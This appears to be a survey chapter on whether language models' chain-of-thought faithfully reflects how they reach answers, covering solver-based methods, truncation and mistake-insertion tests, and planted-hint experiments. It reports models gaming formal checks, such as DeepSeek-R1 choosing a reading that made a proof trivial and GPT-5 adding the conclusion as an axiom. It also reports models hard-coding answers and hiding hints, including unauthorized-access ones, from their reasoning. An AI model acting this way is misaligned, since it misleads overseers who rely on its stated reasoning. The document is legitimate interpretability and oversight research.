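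Codex's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points without the solver, which is also evidence about how the answers were reached. Codex scored 19.6% when it gave an answer with no written steps, so writing out the program hardly helped it predict the result. On most of these problems, therefore, it could not have worked out the answer first and then written code to match.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and accuracy reinforce each other. That was reasonable for the models of 2023 but has not held in general. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, models did worse when they wrote a program for a solver than when they solved the problem directly. The case for systems like Faithful CoT therefore has to rest mainly on the explanations they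 give.

### False statements in a faithful chain

One StrategyQA question is whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The model correctly answered "True", but one of its steps stated that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. Lyu and colleagues still count the answer as faithful to the chain, because the solver derived it from what the model had written. The question came with no documents, so the false step is an error about outside knowledge rather than a failure of groundedness. But the solver runs whatever code it receives, so it would treat a misreading of a supplied document the same way.

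The model can also misunderstand the question. In another of their examples, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 if he eats donuts. The question is how much his weight will differ between the two options after five weeks. The answer is 5 × (1.75 + 1.25) = 15 pounds, but the model's code treats the loss as a gain and computes 8.75 − 6.25 = 2.5. This chain fails in the consistency sense because its last step does not follow from the facts in the question. It is still a good explanation in the process sense, because it shows how the system arrived at 2.5 and a reader can find and correct the faulty line.

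A chain can contain such errors and still lead to a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues asked people with programming experience to review chains that led to correct answers. The reviewers judged 92% of the chains for mathematics problems to be completely correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA, where questions have two possible answers and a model with a bad argument still has a fair chance of picking the right one.

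### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers the route from the code to the answer but not the comments, because nothing in the main experiments forced the code to do what the comments described. Lyu and colleagues tried adding constraints, such as requiring each line of code to use exactly the earlier results listed in its comment. With all the constraints in place, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 points from 80.0% (with a majority vote over 40 samples). A user who cannot read Python and relies on the comments therefore has no guarantee that the comments describe how the answer was reached.

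The translation stage is outside the guarantee too, and Lyu and colleagues describe it as "still opaque". The code for the parking lot shows that the system added 3 and 2, but not what led the model to choose addition. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that a system's inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers had once made this claim about attention, the weights a network uses to combine parts of its input, but later work cast doubt on it. Faithful CoT's design guarantees inherent interpretability only for the second stage.

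This problem is more serious when the model does more of the work while translating the question into code. To find out whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the model recalls the densities of pears and water and writes them into the code, so the solver only has to compare two numbers. At the extreme, a model could solve the parking-lot problem internally and write a one-line program, `answer = 5`. The answer would still come from running the code, but the code wouldn't show how the model reached it.

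Logic-LM (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a similar system, leaves more of the work to the solver by having the model describe the problem without planning the solution. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the model translates "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" as blue_book > yellow_book, and a constraint solver finds the order. A final stage translates the result back into English. On five logic datasets, Logic-LM improved on ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by 18.4% on average.

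Pan and colleagues say that their system's reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Faithfulness in the process sense doesn't require this condition, because a system that derives its answer from a wrong formula still reached the answer that way. The condition makes sense only if faithful reasoning must also agree with the question, so their guarantee combines the two senses.

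The condition is also difficult to check. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model, which revises its formula, but an incorrect formula that is well formed produces no error message. In an example from *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. If the translation omits the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, the solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge and returns "uncertain".

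Some mistranslations make a proof succeed. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step of a proof. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a rule that links winning in a city to winning at the event held there.

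DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial". It then used that reading, which made the premise and the conclusion the same formula. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but could not prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". The Lean checker accepted both proofs. DeepSeek-R1's proof does not show that the model had considered another reading, but its ordinary trace does, although the trace carries no guarantee.

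Kim and colleagues found no systematic pattern of such behaviour when a model produced the translation and the proof in a single pass. When they locked the translation and then asked for the proof separately, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. They caught these additions by comparing the two stages, but their automatic judge did not detect DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

### Solving the problem during translation

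Codex usually could not have solved the problem before writing its code. Current reasoning models often can, and they write a long trace before the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined what such models do in that trace. The study used three models with fully visible traces (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) on 400 problems about scheduling, planning and logic grids. Closed models such as GPT-5 were unsuitable because they provide at most a summary of their reasoning. The models were told to describe the problem formally and let a program find the solution.

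A toy problem illustrates their categories. Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann must be to the left of Bob, and Cy can't be in chair 1. A model that only translates would decide how to represent the chairs and the two rules. If the model also tries out seats in the trace, say by putting Cy in chair 3 and finding that Ann in 1 and Bob in 2 works, it is doing the solver's job. Another language model labelled each paragraph of the traces by category and agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 test paragraphs.

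Of the 2,000 traces, 85% contained this solver-like behaviour, and in 77% the solver-like passages alone contained a complete answer. Amonkar and colleagues then checked whether each program had reused the trace's answer. The table shows their four types of program for the seating problem, and the last column covers only cases where the trace's answer was wrong.

| Type of program | What it would do in the seating problem | Number of programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the trace |
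|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Print "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Put Cy in chair 3 and search for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Search in an order that reaches the trace's answer first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Search all arrangements that obey the rules | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

About 9% of the programs that ran had therefore inherited at least part of their answer. Most of the hard-coded ones came from GPT-OSS on a meeting-planning task in Python. For these programs, the answer does come from the code, as guaranteed, but the model worked it out in an ordinary chain of thought. The usual evaluation of such systems doesn't reveal this, and all 26 hard-coded programs whose trace had a correct answer passed.

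The independent programs support Faithful CoT more, since their code did compute the answer. But they are not entirely separate from the trace. In 37 of the 84 cases where the trace was wrong, the independent program printed the same wrong answer. The model may have misunderstood a rule and repeated the mistake in both places. The labelling model may also have missed subtler ways in which these programs drew on the trace.

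Warnings in the prompt reduced solver-like behaviour by only about a quarter. Withholding the values worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and durations with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. In the parking-lot example, the model would have to write code for N1 cars and N2 arrivals, and it could not hard-code the 5 because the prompt would not contain the 3 or the 2. On the scheduling and meeting problems where they tried this, solver-like text fell by 97% and accuracy did not drop.

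Placeholders stop a model from solving the particular case in advance, even when it would do so silently and a study of visible traces would miss it. They do not show why the model chose one formal description over another, and they work only where a problem's values separate cleanly from its structure. Many questions have no formal version. No solver can decide whether the tenant should renew her lease, so a model that advises her will write an ordinary chain of thought. Researchers can then only test afterwards whether the advice depended on the steps, as Lanham and colleagues did when they altered written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

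## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The paper uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, but its tests measure causal reliance, which is narrower. Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, and did not regard any of them as proof that a trace is faithful.

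Most of the experiments used a 175-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to act as an assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. For each question, the researchers collected 100 traces with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and then asked for the single most likely answer. The traces were four sentences long on average.

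### Four ways to alter a trace

In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to say what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. In the original trace, it multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and chooses 7.2%.

A researcher can test whether such a trace is post-hoc by cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately, a method Lanham and colleagues call early answering. If the model already answers 7.2% after a first sentence that only repeats the question, the later sentences did not change its answer, and it may have settled on that answer before writing them.

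Adding a mistake is another test for post-hoc reasoning. A separate model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continues the trace from there. When the 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the text clearly affected its answer. The researchers judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes to be plausible. Some of the others may not have been errors, in which case the test slightly understates how much the model relies on its written reasoning.

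A trace could also be unfaithful because the model uses it only as extra time. A model performs some computation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a longer trace allows more computation before the answer, regardless of its content. To test this, the researchers replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some datasets it fell slightly. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helped this model. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model does hidden computation while writing ordinary words, because it had probably seen few long rows of dots in training.

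The last possibility is encoded reasoning, in which the model's choice of words or punctuation carries information that human readers cannot see. To test this, a model without access to the question reworded the beginning of each trace, and the original model then continued it. Rewording the whole trace would have shown little, because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, so a hidden code in the wording is unlikely to explain the benefit of reasoning.

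Later researchers have kept the names of these tests but sometimes changed their purpose. *CASE* (2026), a method for improving faithfulness, defines its filler score as the share of answers that change when dots replace the trace. This score measures reliance on the text, whereas the original test measured whether dots could improve accuracy.

### Scoring reliance

For early answering, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the trace it had seen. If m(x) is the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction x of the trace, the score is the area over this curve:

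AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(x)) dx.

A model scores 0 if it gives the same answer no matter how little of the trace it sees, and a higher score means that its answer depends more on the trace. In the other test of post-hoc reasoning, x is the fraction of the trace that comes before the mistake.

As an invented example, take a set of four-sentence traces with these results:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
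|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full trace | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap, 1 − m(x) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the area with trapezoids. Here the four strips are each 0.25 wide and have average heights of 0.55, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, so the area is 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325. Lanham and colleagues calculate a score for each trace length and weight it by how common that length is. If 60% of traces have four sentences and the other 40% have three sentences and a score of 0.20, the overall score is 0.6 × 0.325 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.275.

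This score treats an answer as either the same or different. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) instead compares the answer's probability after each truncation with its probability after the full trace, and averages the difference over all possible truncation points. This also captures cases where the missing text would have made the model more confident without changing its answer.

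The original scores varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
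| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets with the lowest rates.

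A model can rely on its reasoning trace without gaining much accuracy from it. The trace raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA has the second-highest reliance scores, so the model must have changed many answers with little overall improvement. Reliance follows the model's accuracy without a trace much more closely than it follows the gain from having one. Apart from TruthfulQA, the model relied less on its reasoning on datasets where it did better without it.

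Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model ignores its trace when it can already predict the answer, and that larger models would therefore rely on their traces less. To save computation, they tested models of many sizes and measured only how often the answer with reasoning differed from the answer without it. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones, which gained little or nothing from reasoning. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, models relied on their traces less as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning, such as in medicine, may have to choose a less capable model.

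That advice assumes that less reliance means less faithfulness, but Lanham and colleagues weaken this assumption themselves by stating that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might apply a rule internally, settle on the answer and then write down exactly the rule it applied. A model can also rely on a trace that omits something important, such as a user's suggestion that shaped the whole argument. Hint experiments test for this kind of omission. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent knowledge of the model's process, so they could not check their tests against it or decide how much weight to give each one.

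### Answers that survive a mistake

Suppose someone changes a 24 to a 20 in the Huhulian trace, and the model writes that the figure in the question is 24%, corrects it and chooses 7.2%. The model has read the trace closely, but its answer hasn't changed, so it gets the same score as a model that ignored the trace.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to mathematics word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed a number that the answer depended on, and let the same model continue. They read the continuations by hand and called a recovery faithful if the model identified the error and went on to the correct answer, and unfaithful if it reached the correct answer without mentioning any error.

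The two kinds of recovery responded differently to changes in the error. When Yee and colleagues added 101 to a number instead of 1, all three models recovered more often. In GPT-4, acknowledged recoveries rose and silent ones fell. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase came from silent recoveries. They infer that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds. The evidence supports a difference between the kinds, but we can infer little from it about the mechanisms because the direction of the difference varies by model.

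Yee and colleagues use the consistency sense, calling reasoning faithful if it gives "a valid or reasonable argument" for the conclusion, although they cite Jacovi and Goldberg. A silent recovery fails in both senses because the written steps no longer support the answer, and the model must have obtained the answer from something other than the altered number. An acknowledged recovery is consistent, and it gives no reason to think the trace misreports the process.

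Lanham and colleagues can accept most of this objection. A changed answer shows that the text had an effect, as they claim, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous until someone reads the continuation. Their mistake scores are therefore better treated as a lower limit on how much the model used the text.

Reading continuations at scale is difficult, however. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into correct traces by Google's Gemma-2-9B and had a language model sort the 21,238 continuations into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. This judge classed 4.0% of the correct recoveries as silent under one version of its instructions and 89.2% under another. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of a sample of 500, and the version that gave 89.2% matched their judgement most closely. Most recoveries in this model were therefore probably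 silent, and the objection applies to only a minority of the unchanged answers.

### Capable models and easy questions

A model's score may also reflect how good it is at the task. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on model size with three families of open models. They used the simple measure, the share of questions on which the answer is the same with and without a trace. In two of the families, beyond a certain size, larger models again relied less on their traces. The turning point was about 1 billion parameters in one family and apparently below 7 billion in another, so it is not always 13 billion.

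Bentham and colleagues then noticed that weak models often favour one letter. A model that almost always answers A will give the same answer with and without a trace, but this has nothing to do with reasoning. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by N, the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled.

Two models with the same raw score can have very different corrected scores. Suppose that each repeats its answer on 80% of four-option questions. The weak model favours A and picks the same letter after a shuffle 80% of the time, so its corrected score is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. The strong model follows the content of the options, and its chosen option stays under the same letter only 25% of the time, so its corrected score is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2. The corrected score can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage.

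After this correction, the score rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues dispute that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning, and they caution against using the measure to assess faithfulness. They suggest that a capable model may already have the information from its trace stored in its parameters, and so be able to answer without writing it down.

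The correlation is less of a problem for the measure as a test of reliance. If capable models can answer without a trace, their answers should depend on it less, as Lanham and colleagues predicted. The weak step is inferring that a trace is unfaithful because the answer depends little on it.

For example, a model that can answer 4 to the juggler question without writing any steps has an early-answering score of 0, whether or not it uses the written 8 when the trace is there. Truncation shows that the model didn't need the text, but not whether the model used it. The same problem arose with the loan applicant who had both missed payments and heavy debt, because removing either reason alone didn't change the refusal.

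An inserted mistake is more informative here because the text and the question then lead to different answers. If the model reads a 10 in place of the 8 and answers 5, it used the text even though it did not need to. This is still uncommon on easy questions. Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed inserted errors to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 86.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks where its accuracy was 57.9%, it did so in 40.9%. The kind of error does not explain the gap, because Gemma followed 64.5% of the numerical errors they inserted in a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

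Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so their result agrees with the pattern Bentham and colleagues found. But they avoid the disputed inference by calling what they measure "load-bearingness" and distinguishing it from a true report of the internal computation.

### Splitting the question

If a model relies little on its written reasoning because it can answer directly, one remedy is to make direct answers harder. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this by having a model break a question into subquestions. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed, answers them with 1996 and 2004, and concludes that The Shins formed first.

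In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes all the subquestions and answers in one continuous text. In *factored decomposition*, it answers each subquestion in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the original question, so it cannot adjust the dates to fit an answer it is already likely to give. A final prompt then presents the original question with the collected answers. The table shows averages over four datasets with 300 questions each, for an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3.

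| Method | Accuracy | AOC, early answering (0 to 100) | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% |

Factored decomposition roughly doubled the early-answering score and more than tripled the effect of a mistake, but lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. Unlike Faithful CoT, it does not guarantee that the answer depends on the written reasoning, because the final prompt still includes the original question and the model can ignore the subanswers.

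The results for chain-of-thought decomposition are harder to interpret. Inserted mistakes changed its answers three times as often as with an ordinary trace, but its early-answering score was almost the same, and it lost more accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer. Perhaps a subanswer such as "The Shins were formed in 1996" looks like an established fact, so the model accepts it even after someone has changed the date. The model would then be relying more on its written reasoning, but it would also be easier to mislead. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the test results to rank the methods, and acknowledged that better tools for examining models internally could change their conclusions.

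### Side effects of altering the text

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that when deleting a sentence or adding a mistake changes the answer, the cause may be the missing or false information and not that the model was following the argument. They inserted a sentence that reveals the answer at different places in otherwise unchanged traces. Depending on where the sentence was placed, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the added-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54.

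Their alternative test keeps every line but scrambles the order. The score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer, averaged over the scrambled versions. When they moved the revealing sentence, this score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. They interpret this as stability, but relative to its size, the score varied about as much as the score for added mistakes. Scrambling can also fail to detect that a model relies on its written reasoning. If the juggler's two steps appear in reverse order, "8 / 2 = 4" still contains the answer, and a model that reads it there would score close to 0.

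Yu and colleagues have better evidence, from training, that a high score can come from poor reasoning as well as from real reliance on the trace. They rewarded a small model, Gemma-3-4B, for correct answers with high early-answering scores, which rise when cutting the trace short changes the answer. The model's traces averaged 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 when they rewarded correct answers alone, and only 27% of the traces explicitly derived the final answer. A trace with little useful content can leave the model close to guessing, and cutting the text easily changes a guess. Rewarding sensitivity to added mistakes reduced the share of traces with self-corrections from 18% to 12%, which makes sense because a model that corrects the added mistakes scores badly on that test.

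To check the tests directly, researchers need cases where they know which explanation is true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such cases in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing the information stored in models.

In one example, the question is whether Paris is the capital of France. One edited version of the model treats Berlin as the capital, and the other treats London as the capital. Both answer "No", but "because Berlin is the capital" is a true explanation only for the first. A good test should score the true explanation above the false one, and a test that scored at random would do so half the time.

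No test beat chance on all four tasks with both models in the main experiment. On one fact-checking task, the filler test ranked the true explanation higher in 82.4% of pairs with Qwen2.5-7B but in only 28.0% with Gemma-2-9B. The paraphrasing test was the most reliable, performing significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. These results depend on whether the edits worked, and in the analogy task they often seem not to have. Zaman and Srivastava also used mostly synthetic explanations instead of the models' own traces. Their study is a good reason not to trust any one of these scores alone, but it is weaker evidence about how the tests perform on ordinary reasoning.

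### Longer traces from reasoning models

Models trained to reason write much longer traces than the four-sentence traces of 2023, and much of that text can come after the answer has settled. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct when the models saw only the first quarter of their traces. The share of the trace needed depends on the task. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), it was typically close to zero for simple factual questions, around 80% for GSM8K, and near 90% for graduate-level science and AIME problems.

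Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. They cut off the remaining traces after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gemma-4-26B, this came after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the dataset, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Later sentences often contained hedges and checks, but these had little effect on the answer.

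The text before the boundary did affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers before it in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact first part when the later text was altered, but had no later text to help it recover when the first part was altered. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models, finds that cutting late steps does little harm on tasks with simple answers but removes real computation on harder ones.

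Reasoning models look much less dependent on their traces when they can keep reasoning after a trace is altered. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered traces by nine open-weight models on problems all nine had solved. The alterations included wrong steps, false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The models, especially the larger ones, nearly always recovered. Jia and Mu likewise found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed inserted errors less than ordinary models did.

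The added-mistakes score seems to understate how much such models rely on their reasoning. It shows almost no reliance because the inserted mistakes seldom changed the final answer, but they did change what the models wrote next. Given a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. A wrong step lengthened the traces of eight of the nine models by between 9% and 32%. Scalena and colleagues found more dependence partly because they required an immediate answer, which gave the models no chance to correct the mistake.

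Paraphrasing had a larger effect than it did in 2023. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the trace so far, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. They found that the rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and that the models continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase, and the traces usually became shorter. The loss of doubt is a simpler explanation for the lower accuracy than a hidden code, though a code could also produce this result. The wording of a trace can therefore affect the answer without concealing any information from the reader.

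## Testing whether the reasoning admits what influenced the answer

To test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers plant an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Lanham and colleagues' tests, which alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, cannot show whether it leaves out an influence. If a user's remark leads a model to argue for answer A, altering that argument may well change the answer, so the reasoning would score well for reliance even if it never mentioned the remark.

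### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint added, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher keeps the case. All other cases drop out.
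4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the second trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of traces that acknowledge the hint, counting only cases where the model switched to the hinted option. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 400 questions without a hint and then again with one. With the hint, it keeps its answer on 300, switches to the hinted option on 80 and switches to some other option on 20. If 28 of the 80 traces where it switched to the hinted option mention the hint, the rate is 28 / 80 = 35%.

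The rate does not measure how often a model fails to mention an influence across all the questions. A second model might follow the hint on only 4 of the 400 questions and mention it once. Its rate of 25% is lower, but it followed the hint without mentioning it on only 3 questions, compared with 52 for the first model.

Some researchers also look at the excluded cases, where the cue doesn't change the answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025), models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue in those cases either. The paper counts this as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict if faithfulness means accurately reporting the internal process, because a trace doesn't need to report a cue that made no difference.

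Turpin and colleagues introduced the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they gave no explicit hint but reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position and argued for it in detail even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

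Two years later, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) ran the experiment on models trained to reason at length. It compares the hint to a note slipped to a student before an exam. An honest student who used the note would say so. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a group of hints that included an answer obtained through unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

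The traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that a model will include more in its reasoning if it relies on that reasoning more. Disclosure of the hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

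In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. In one example, a trace about cancer risk abruptly switches from the correct option to the hinted one.

Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice quizzes with planted hints are contrived, and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. A harder task might force a model to write down the information it is using.

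### Results for newer models

Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates had little relation to model size. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

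These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they are poor evidence that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in the later one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The unauthorized-access hint, for example, included an explicit instruction to use the information, whereas Anthropic's left the choice to the model.

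Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so part of the gap may be due to short responses that don't explain anything. Either way, a user who sees only the final response usually wouldn't find out about the hint.

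### What counts as a mention

The judge's standard can change the result as much as the choice of model does. Young's study of classifiers compares Claude Sonnet 4 with a pipeline that first searches each trace for set phrases, such as "professor suggested", and accepts any match. The pipeline passes only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The two methods judged the same traces:

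| What the hint tells the model | Cases | Disclosed, according to the pipeline | Disclosed, according to Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
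| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor hint shows why the pipeline and Sonnet differ. In a typical trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this because the model mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because the model gives its analysis as the reason for the answer. The pipeline accepted 883 professor cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted 2 that the pipeline rejected.

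Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's reading of this trace is better if faithfulness means accurately reporting the internal process. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so the trace's statement that it reached B independently is probably false. The looser standard is enough for an overseer who only wants to know when someone has tried to influence the model.

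Sonnet is not always stricter than the pipeline. It accepted one trace that said D was "most consistent with the expected format" because it interpreted that phrase as a reference to the metadata. No human labelled the traces, so nobody knows which method makes fewer mistakes. The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet.

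In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) explicitly require the trace to state a decision to tailor the answer, because a model can mention a user's view once and then argue for it throughout the trace without recording the decision to adopt it. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, on questions with no agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

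Each prompt contained a cue to the user's preferences. Some cues summarized these preferences directly, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as it might when an AI agent looks something up.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The difference in rate between the two cue locations ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but reproduced these patterns.

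Gema and colleagues measure silent adoption, or how often an influence goes unreported across all answers, by multiplying the share of answers that follow the cue by the share of those whose traces don't state the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of their traces state the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in silent adoption between tool cues and user cues by at most 7 percentage points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because silent adoption of user cues rose.

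An answer can match a cue without being caused by it. The prompts covered two opposing preferences for each question, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match as many as half of the cues. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases where the model was noncommittal without a cue. But if models ignore cues from tools more often, coincidental matches could still account for part of the gap.

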